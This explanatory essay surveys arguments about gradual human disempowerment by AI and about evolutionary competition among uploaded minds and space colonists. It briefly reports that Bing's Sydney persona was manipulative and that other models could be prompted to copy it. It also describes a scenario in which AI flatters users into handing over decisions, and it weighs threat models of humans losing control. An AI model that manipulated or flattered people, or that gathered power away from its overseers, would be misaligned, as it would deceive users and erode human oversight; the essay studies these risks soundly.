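Most people live on wages and spend them on things that firms make, so firms need people as workers and as customers. If machines could do every job for less than a person can live on, a firm that kept its human staff would lose to one that replaced them, much as Alexander's garment maker would if he raised wages. Firms might also need human customers less. A mine could sell metal to a factory that makes mining robots, and the factory could sell the robots to the mine. Both could grow without selling anything to households.

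Governments rely on people's work too. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. Suppose schooling a child costs $150,000 and raises the taxes that child later pays by $300,000. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for the schooling. If competition from machines cut the extra tax to $50,000, the government would lose $100,000 on each child it schooled, and it would do better financially to build data centres instead.

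Culture has depended on people even more directly, because only people could pass it on. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that this was a weak safeguard, since customs that harm their followers tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that keep them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI systems could keep writing about and recommending such a creed even after all its followers had died.

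Sahoo gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney were likely to enter the training data of later models, and researchers found they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. But users had encouraged the persona and journalists had written the stories, so in this case AI was taking part in human culture more than replacing it.

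### When one loss leads to another

People can often use their influence in one area to repair damage in another. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote to tax the firms that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues think that such corrections could fail together. If firms no longer need workers, strikes put little pressure on them, and unions lose the dues that pay for political campaigns. Politicians then hear more from firms than from workers. If people also get most of their news and advice from AI, they may come to see the change as natural and demand less.

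Sahoo thinks culture is the most dangerous of the three areas. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops mattering, but a culture that changes what they want also changes what they would object to. The descendants of Alexander's rats, for example, would not complain that art was gone. This makes the claim hard to test, because contentment could mean either that nothing is wrong or that people have stopped noticing what is wrong.

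Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asks in his detailed critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why this feedback should work against people. They start out with money, votes and cultural influence, and could use each to protect the others. As Davidson reads the paper he is critiquing, the feedback turns against people mainly because their work loses value. Much therefore depends on whether people can keep their wealth and power when nobody needs their labour.

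### States that live on oil

Governments that live on oil money provide a partial test, because they need less from their people than governments that live on taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that developing countries that produced oil were about 50% more likely than others to be autocracies.

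Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries can't show that oil was the cause of autocracy. A weak government might keep a country autocratic and also keep it from developing other industries, leaving it dependent on oil. For *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Venezuela, for instance, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

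In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did little to prevent democracy before about 1980, but that autocracies with a lot of oil were less likely to become democratic afterwards. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry. The timing supports the idea that rulers who get money without taxing people can neglect them. But other things also changed around 1980, so it does not prove that nationalisation made the difference.

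Norway shows that oil need not weaken a democracy. It found its first large oil field in 1969, when it already had a long-established parliament and a capable civil service. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per citizen, and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. It still taxes wages and purchases heavily, so it continues to depend on its people. Norway is therefore good evidence that institutions built before a windfall can survive it, but weaker evidence that they could survive the end of human work.

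The small Gulf monarchies are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Almost nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few political rights. Citizens pay no income tax, yet they receive free healthcare and well-paid government jobs. The state is generous to the people whose labour it needs least, probably because its rulers share a national identity with them and want their loyalty. So governments can have reasons to look after people besides needing their labour, but citizens who depend on a ruler's generosity have little power if he changes his mind.

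### From oil to machines

Even a state rich in oil needs people to pump it and soldiers to protect the government. In Iran in late 1978, striking oil workers cut production by more than half, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government collapsed. Automated oil fields and an automated army would have given the Shah a better chance of keeping power, so a machine-run economy could remove protections that people in oil states still have, such as the ability to strike or refuse to fight.

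In another respect, the comparison may be too gloomy. Oil revenue often goes straight to the government, whereas income from AI would first go to companies and their shareholders, and governments would have to tax it. Owners might then bargain for rights in return, as Tilly thought taxpayers in Europe did. But a few hundred large owners could get protection for themselves without winning anything for everyone else.

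Today's leading AI countries also differ from most oil states in how they started. Andersen and Ross found that oil helped autocracies last. This doesn't imply that new wealth would destroy an established democracy, so the parallel with oil states is more worrying for China than for the United States.

### Owning the machines

Davidson thinks people could stay in charge by owning capital. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human, and superhuman AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. Davidson expects this to make a small number of people extremely powerful, but he does not see why it would leave everyone powerless.

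The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owning capital won't keep people in power. His example is Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics but became minor players within 100 to 200 years. They owned farmland, while the best returns came from factories and railways. He argues that investors can't avoid this by buying a share of everything, because most growth comes from new firms that outsiders find hard to buy into.

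Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and it grows by 20% a year, while the other 1% is in new ventures that they can't invest in and that grow by 30% a year. After about 57 years, people's share has fallen to half, though their wealth has grown more than 30,000-fold. They could be very rich and still be losing control, which is bad for people who want to choose the future but much less so for people who mainly want to live well.

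This example doesn't specify who owns the new ventures. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter answered, probably correctly, that such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people, so they favour humans who already have access.

A commenter on Millidge's essay points to a more basic difference between the two cases. The industrialists whom aristocrats faced were working for themselves, but if AI reliably served its owners, it would be as if a large share of the industrialists had worked to enrich the aristocracy. Ownership can also seem more secure than it is, because a state has to enforce it. The same co-author points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

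Supporting people would at least become cheap relative to total output. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year, and every unit they reinvest adds 0.3 units to the next year's output. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 10 units a year on its people and reinvests the rest. The second country's output never falls more than 10% behind. But if it spent a tenth of its output every year, it would have only half its rival's output after about 30 years and would keep falling further behind. A country can therefore keep up with its rivals much more easily if it pays its people a fixed income than if it pays them a fixed share of its wealth. Rulers might still choose not to pay even the fixed income.

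### Who would still be in control

Davidson also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI obeyed them. There might be only a few dozen such people, and honest AI advisers could warn them before it was too late. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what people intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

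Kulveit replies that people at the top of an institution often serve it more than they direct it. Britain collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. A government's AI might similarly serve the state as a whole, leaving officials to approve whatever the AI proposed. Making the AI obey the president personally would avoid that but turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship.

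The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks. Another commenter on Davidson's critique points out that British kings did not give up power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to those who refused. This history shows that people can hold a title without real power, but it also suggests that rulers tend to notice when they are losing power and fight back.

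Tyler Cowen makes a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He asks when humans were ever in control. He also notes that a person is already helpless against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite this way. Chinese and American AI systems seem unlikely to conspire with each other, so he expects checks and balances to last. This answers fears of a conspiracy well, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no conspiracy, and rivalry between countries could make it worse by putting whichever one automated more slowly at a disadvantage.

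### Personal AI and time to respond

If each person had an AI representative that worked only for them, it could read contracts, follow politics and argue on their behalf. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that this would help a little. But corporations and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more computing power. At present, someone who sues a large company faces better-paid lawyers, but both sides rely on human brains, so an individual can sometimes outwit the company. A cheap AI system would have less chance of outwitting an expensive one.

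A corporation's AI systems could also share information and pursue one plan, while millions of personal AI systems would have to reconcile their users' different aims. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state that works to empower its citizens. He admits that nobody has a good theory of bargaining between parties of very unequal intelligence. Equal access to computing power might narrow the gap, but a government would have to provide that access, which would give citizens the means to resist the government.

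Davidson's other main reason for optimism is that gradual problems leave time to act. People could watch the effects, learn from them and use AI to design better institutions. He suggests that governments could tax AI to give everyone an investment fund, and let people spend only the returns. Each person would have something like a small version of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and governments would not need to decide every year to redistribute money.

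Time helps only if people agree that something is wrong and are willing to act. American regulators took nearly 50 years to limit leaded petrol after workers died making it. Another of the disempowerment paper's co-authors says leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then leave everything to their AI systems. The more leaders accepted such terms, the harder it would be for others to refuse and still compete.

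Davidson also tried to write the best version of the argument he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, AI systems serve their users imperfectly but don't seek power. Companies sell AI that flatters people because customers prefer it to AI that tells them hard truths. People come to believe that handing more decisions to AI is right, and anyone who objects earns less. He still considers this unlikely, partly because businesses need truthful answers about anything they can check. Another reason for doubt, from a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that most shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, yet those companies still serve them fairly well.

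### Signs of declining dependence

Workers' share of income has fallen in the United States, but the cause is unclear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers received 53.8% of the income from nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before 2012, a decade before ChatGPT was released. Economists have attributed the decline to foreign trade, the growth of dominant firms and older kinds of automation, among other causes.

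Direct studies of AI have mostly found small effects on work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average changes of more than 2%. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release.

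Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, though they too saw tentative signs of slower hiring among the young.

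It is even harder to tell whether voters are losing influence because of AI. Freedom House, which rates political rights around the world, recorded its 19th consecutive annual decline in global freedom in 2024, so the trend began long before modern chatbots. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, conversations with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. AI can therefore change some people's opinions, but that isn't evidence that politicians need their votes any less.

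Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, including the share of popular works that people make and the share of recommendations that people choose. The index could reveal a trend that separate studies miss. But a fall in the index wouldn't necessarily mean that people were worse off, since they might enjoy a song that a machine wrote.

These findings are at most weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which mainly concerns AI that can replace people in almost every role. But they mean the argument still rests mostly on reasoning and on imperfect parallels such as oil states.

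### Whether capital already runs itself

The philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, makes the much more sweeping claim that people are only material that capitalism uses until it can do without them. *Machinic Desire* (1993) describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. In Land's account, profit pays for better machines, which bring in more profit. *Meltdown* (1994) predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

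Land thinks capital has never been under human control. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions have needed people and could stop needing them. Their claim is easier to test, because firms and states differ in how much they rely on people, and researchers can compare how these institutions treat people. Land treats capital as a single process, which leaves no rivals for selection to act on. He could also call any successful restriction, such as the ban on leaded petrol, a temporary delay, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his view.

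Kulveit also rejects Mechanize's argument that the future of technology is already fixed, replying in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that it ignores human agency. He accepts that humanity coordinates poorly today but thinks it is slowly becoming more capable of acting on purpose. If he is right, the timing of reform matters, because governments have more reason to grant people lasting rights and a share of the wealth while they still rely on them for taxes and soldiers than they will once machines can supply both.

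## Copyable minds and the settlement of space

People live on a single planet and take years to raise a child, which limits how fast competition can change them. Several writers have asked what would survive competition if neither limit held. They usually start from uploading, a hypothetical process in which a machine scans a brain in enough detail for a computer to run the mind. Nobody knows how to do this, but an uploaded mind could be copied like any other file, and each copy would start as an adult with all the original's skills.

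### Wages when workers can copy themselves

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy of uploaded minds, which he calls ems (short for emulations). He expects competition to push their wages down close to the cost of running them. If an em earns $50,000 a year and its computer costs $1,000 a year, whoever pays for another copy can make $49,000 a year from it, so people keep making copies. If employers' total spending on this kind of work stays the same, the wage falls to $1,000 once there are 50 times as many workers, which takes fewer than six doublings.

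Economic growth would not keep up with the growth of an upload population for long. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that such a population might double in days or less. Even a civilisation that settled space in every direction at the speed of light could not gain resources that fast indefinitely. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income but allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

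Ems who individually refused low pay could do almost nothing to keep wages up. If 99 ems in 100 refused to work for less than $10,000 a year, copies of the hundredth could fill all their jobs after seven doublings. Copies would also be less likely than early farmers' children to give up the more competitive way of life, because each would start with exactly the original's attitude to work. A law limiting copying could keep wages up, but only if it bound everyone.

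Hanson is fairly cheerful about this world. An em on a subsistence wage need never be hungry or ill and could live in luxurious virtual surroundings that cost almost nothing, but it would spend most of its waking life working.

### Losing play, or losing consciousness

Bostrom doubts that the minds left by such competition would have lives worth wanting. In the milder of his two scenarios, the uploads that prosper do nothing but work. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship partly because a taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. An upload that gave up these pleasures might get slightly more done and so pay for slightly more copies of itself. Eventually the whole population might do dull, repetitive work all the time, like the rats in Alexander's story that gave up art to forage.

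In the other scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their thinking. An upload that seldom does its accounts rents an arithmetic module when it needs one. Later it rents a language module, and then one that makes decisions about its life. Modules that fit a common standard are more useful, so standard parts gradually replace whole minds. An upload that insists on doing everything itself falls behind. The result could be a rich and technologically brilliant civilisation in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom would not mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines had lives that mattered, but he calls this outcome "an uninhabited society".

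Both scenarios depend on what turns out to be efficient. A language module might work well only with the decision-making module it developed alongside, so whole minds would keep their advantage. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to rely on it. Play might also survive as a signal of ability, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. But uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as a bank now checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his appearance.

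Bostrom also sees little comfort in evolution having produced ever richer minds so far, because this is weak evidence that the trend is reliable. Even if it happened on only one in a thousand planets with life, everyone able to think about it would live on one of those planets.

Eudaemonic minds, Bostrom's term for those that keep consciousness and play, could lose in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might keep everything they own while more competitive minds take everything else. Bostrom considers both outcomes disastrous because most of the universe's resources would support nothing of value. Someone who mainly wants people like themselves to go on living well would find the second outcome much easier to accept.

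### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

One way to protect eudaemonic minds would be to prevent more competitive kinds from arising. Software that checks every copy against the original could eliminate random mutations. But minds also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or exchange modules, and preventing that might require a society in which nothing new could happen. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, so the competitive kind would exist from the start.

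Bostrom therefore prefers to change which minds competition favours. Suppose minds that outsource their thinking earn 20% more than eudaemonic ones. A tax of one-sixth on their income would cancel this advantage, much as a tax on dumping cancels the dirty paper mill's advantage. Society could still use these minds for the tasks they did best, and could spend the revenue subsidising eudaemonic ones.

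Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that eudaemonic minds could look after themselves by spending their own money on the lives they want. Richer competitors might rob them or get unfair laws passed, and their own values might change over time. They would also face a free-rider problem. A million people might want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make so little difference that all of them might spend their money on something else.

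Bostrom thinks a single country could not solve the problem with taxes, because it would grow more slowly than its rivals and lose out to them. If its economy grew by 10% a year and a rival's by 12%, the rival would gain a tenfold lead in about 130 years. An economy of uploads could gain that lead much sooner. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a permanent alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code shared by everyone. He acknowledges that it might also become a permanent global tyranny.

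Bostrom's argument is weaker if protecting eudaemonic minds costs a fixed sum each year, like a fixed income for people replaced by machines, because a country could pay that without falling ever further behind. The country would also be safe if it could easily defend itself, which is one of Assadi's three conditions for escaping an evolutionary future. Bostrom presents the dystopias as possibilities and does not claim that evolution is heading toward them.

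### The race between the stars

Bostrom's tax would be much harder to enforce among colonists travelling away at close to the speed of light than on Earth, where a government could at least try to collect it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how competition would affect such colonists. A small craft, which he calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up resources there, and launches more seeds towards other oases. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and tough to make them, and how far to send them.

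Colonists at the front of the expansion face a trade-off between advancing quickly and saving up resources before they launch seeds. Suppose each hop is 10 light-years and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so the journey takes 20 years. Cautious colonists wait 80 years before launching, and ten of their seeds survive to found colonies. Hasty colonists wait only 30 years, and one of their seeds survives. Each hop takes the cautious 100 years and the hasty 50, so the hasty advance at a fifth of the speed of light, twice as fast as the cautious. After 10,000 years the hasty are 1,000 light-years ahead and have already taken the best oases in the cautious colonists' path.

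Hanson writes the problem at the front as:

maximise x / T, subject to R / (C × A) ≥ 1

The distance of a hop is x, and T is the time from one landing to the next. R is the resources a colony has for launching seeds, C is the resources one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive. The condition is that each colony must, on average, found at least one other.

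Colonists who could found more than one new colony would have resources to spare, which they could use to travel faster. Competition therefore continues until colonists at the front found exactly one new colony each on average, although each may launch a vast number of seeds. Nearly everything they build is lost on the way. They also put great effort into making the seeds tough. If the danger is the same along the whole route and only one plain seed in a trillion would survive the journey, doubling the seeds' toughness would raise that to one in a million.

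In Hanson's model, selection favours colonists who care about keeping up with the front, whatever else they originally wanted. Those who fall behind inherit the same preferences and hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would likewise leave anything that takes too long to exploit, perhaps including most starlight. He was trying to explain why a colonised galaxy might still look empty from Earth, and his model does not measure happiness or suffering.

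This result holds only if colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them, nobody can own an oasis before reaching it, and the expansion lasts long enough to weed out slower strategies. Hanson admits that he hardly considered agreements between colonies, or later waves of slower colonists with different preferences. Those slower colonists could use much of what the first wave left, so the loss might be far smaller than the paper's title suggests.

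Long hops would also weaken selection. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, describes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which a single solar system sends probes directly to every galaxy within reach. With hops of 10 light-years, colonists would need 100 million generations to cross a billion light-years, whereas a direct probe would need one. *Space races* contrasts direct probes with Hanson's model and adds that fewer generations mean less evolutionary pressure. Competition between the civilisations that launch the probes could still affect how they behave.

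In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) put more weight on coordination. He argued that whether future colonists plunder or preserve their surroundings depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

### Labour, values and the things people value

In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how far coordination could solve this problem. By goodness he means things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He assumes that a good long-term future needs at least some powerful agents trying to bring such things about.

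Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things people value. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what they value. He expects human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI can do everything. But human values could still compete if AI systems worked for people as faithfully as the guard works for the parents. People could then spend the AI systems' earnings on music or friendship, even though neither made anyone more productive.

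Carlsmith sets aside the possibilities that AI systems will be unfaithful and that developers will find it harder to train them to pursue what is good than to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Even with perfectly obedient AI, some values might be a handicap because of what they require.

Carlsmith distinguishes this handicap from negative-sum competition. If all the colonists in Hanson's model would prefer to travel more slowly and keep more resources, they share an interest in agreeing to do so, however hard the agreement is to enforce. He is fairly hopeful that better technology will help rivals make credible promises.

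No agreement can help if one side wants what the other is trying to prevent. Carlsmith therefore turns to the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy any rival's strategy. The name comes from a type of mathematical proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, since the first player could use it instead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If people and their obedient AI systems start with 99% of the world's resources, they might keep about 99% of the influence by doing whatever a hostile AI would do in their place.

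The usual illustration is a contest between someone who wants to create happiness and a machine that wants to make paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences, and can pursue them in the same way until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips.

### Agents that want only growth

Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent that wants to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. He calls such agents locusts, a name he came to regret because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose an agent could travel 1% faster by burning up each galaxy it reached. The paperclip machine would gladly agree to a slower race to avoid wasting so much metal. A locust would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies. It would also refuse an arms treaty if it enjoyed building weapons.

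A 1% difference in speed could largely decide who settles space. Suppose a civilisation that refuses to burn galaxies starts 10 light-years ahead of a growth-maximiser that is moving in the same direction 1% faster. The growth-maximiser gains about one light-year in every hundred and takes the lead after about 1,000 light-years, a small fraction of the width of our galaxy.

Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps:

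- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a cost and its rival would ignore.
- Good agents may have to protect biological humans, who are fragile.
- They may spend more on making sure that their successors share their values.
- Their values may be harder to persuade others of.
- They may stop to think about whether they are making a mistake.

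The paper mill that treated its waste had a handicap of this kind. But rivals often have scruples and weaknesses of their own. Carlsmith admits that he can make the strategy-stealing assumption fail if he can give the opponent any values he likes. That matters only if such an opponent would ever exist and become powerful.

Someone might create a growth-maximiser deliberately or by accident, but selection could also produce one gradually. Agents pursue power and resources as means to other ends, and those that begin to enjoy power and resources for their own sake may do slightly better. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson similarly predicts that our descendants will mainly value reproduction. He thinks only a strong government of the whole civilisation could prevent this, by stopping evolution, and only until the civilisation met aliens.

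However, competition may not have a single winner. Carlsmith observes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. The best strategy for crossing empty space might be poor at holding a rich galaxy against neighbours.

### Whether patience is enough

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) rejected the idea that natural selection favours selfishness. He argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whether for themselves or for strangers, and that the people who care most about the future will do most to shape the next generation. He therefore predicted that the future would probably be much more altruistic than the present.

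This works well against people who want to enjoy their wealth now, because they will have less left to influence the future with, but less well against growth-maximisers, who are at least as patient as any altruist. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, argues that we have no principled way to put precise odds on a good future, because it depends on how so many unknown factors interact.

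In a race to settle space, a patient civilisation could burn galaxies as fast as its rivals until the race was nearly over, then use whatever remained. Its craft would need to carry instructions for what to do at the end, but these would add very little to the load of engines, tools and star maps. If the instructions slowed the craft by one part in a billion, a rival starting 10 light-years behind would have to travel 10 billion light-years to catch up. The rival would gain little by then, because the expansion of the universe has already put galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away permanently out of reach.

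A patient civilisation loses the galaxies it has to burn for speed. If galaxies are spread evenly and it burns all those in the first 90% of the distance, the remaining shell still contains 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). That would be an enormous number, but nearly three-quarters of the galaxies would be gone. If burning a galaxy hardly increases speed, the civilisation doesn't need to burn many and loses far fewer. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because it depends on engines that do not exist.

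Patience would also require colonists to act like growth-maximisers for billions of years without becoming growth-maximisers. Error-correcting software could preserve their original instructions, but the colonists might still reinterpret them as they learned.

### Whether defence is easy in space

A civilisation that saves its resources also has to defend them. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will be easier than attack at about 80%, because attackers would have to send huge forces across vast distances. On this basis he estimated that letting growth-maximisers compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. Large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge, and some weapon might set off a chain reaction that no defence could stop.

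The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Colonists would evolve into species with different beliefs, living too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and each species would have reason to fear the others. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this argument largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

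Even a perfect defence protects only the territory a civilisation already holds. The growth-maximisers could still reach most unclaimed galaxies first, leaving good values safe but confined to a small region. That would be the second outcome Bostrom calls a disaster, so the 20% estimate seems too low unless good civilisations can also expand about as fast.

### What might survive anyway

A universe of growth-maximisers might be less bleak than it sounds, because they might be conscious. Carlsmith expects them to be highly intelligent, since they would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit one another. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be too. Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers assumes instead that a system can do all this without being conscious. Researchers do not understand consciousness well enough to rule out either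 view.

Consciousness alone would not make such lives good, since a conscious mind can suffer. Cooperation might also survive because allies are useful, but that gives the strong no reason to be kind to those who can offer nothing in return. Carlsmith suggests the result might resemble nature today, with great variety and ingenuity alongside constant conflict.

When an audience member suggested that markets reward those who give others what they want, Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay. A market in which unconscious machines traded staples for paperclips could work perfectly without benefiting anyone.

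### Limiting competition before it spreads

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least against agents that want only growth. People might have to forbid the creation of such agents, or restrict reproduction, weapons or the settlement of space. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the actions of Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The authority that enforced the measures would bring the same dangers of tyranny and stagnation as any singleton.

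His case is strongest for a narrow ban on growth-maximisers. An altruist and a paperclip-maker can bargain, so there is no need to suppress everyone with unusual values. But the ban might be hard to apply, because many firms and states already pursue growth partly for its own sake, and officials would have to decide how much was too much. It could also fail if it missed even one growth-maximiser with a real speed advantage. If the advantage were tiny and defence were easy, the ban would hardly be worth the danger of enforcing it. Its value therefore depends on facts about engines and weapons that people might learn before they settle distant galaxies.

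That is a reason to wait before launching anything, as Bostrom suggests a singleton could do while it learned to control its colonists. Each year of waiting would shrink the distance anyone could ever reach by about one light-year in 16 billion, and the number of reachable galaxies by about one part in five billion. A delay of 1,000 years would put about one five-millionth of them out of reach. But everyone would have to wait, because a single group that launched probes early, at close to the speed of light, would gain a lead of up to 1,000 light-years that nobody could close. Preventing this would mean watching every possible launch site for a thousand years, which would require much the same kind of authority that Carlsmith fears.
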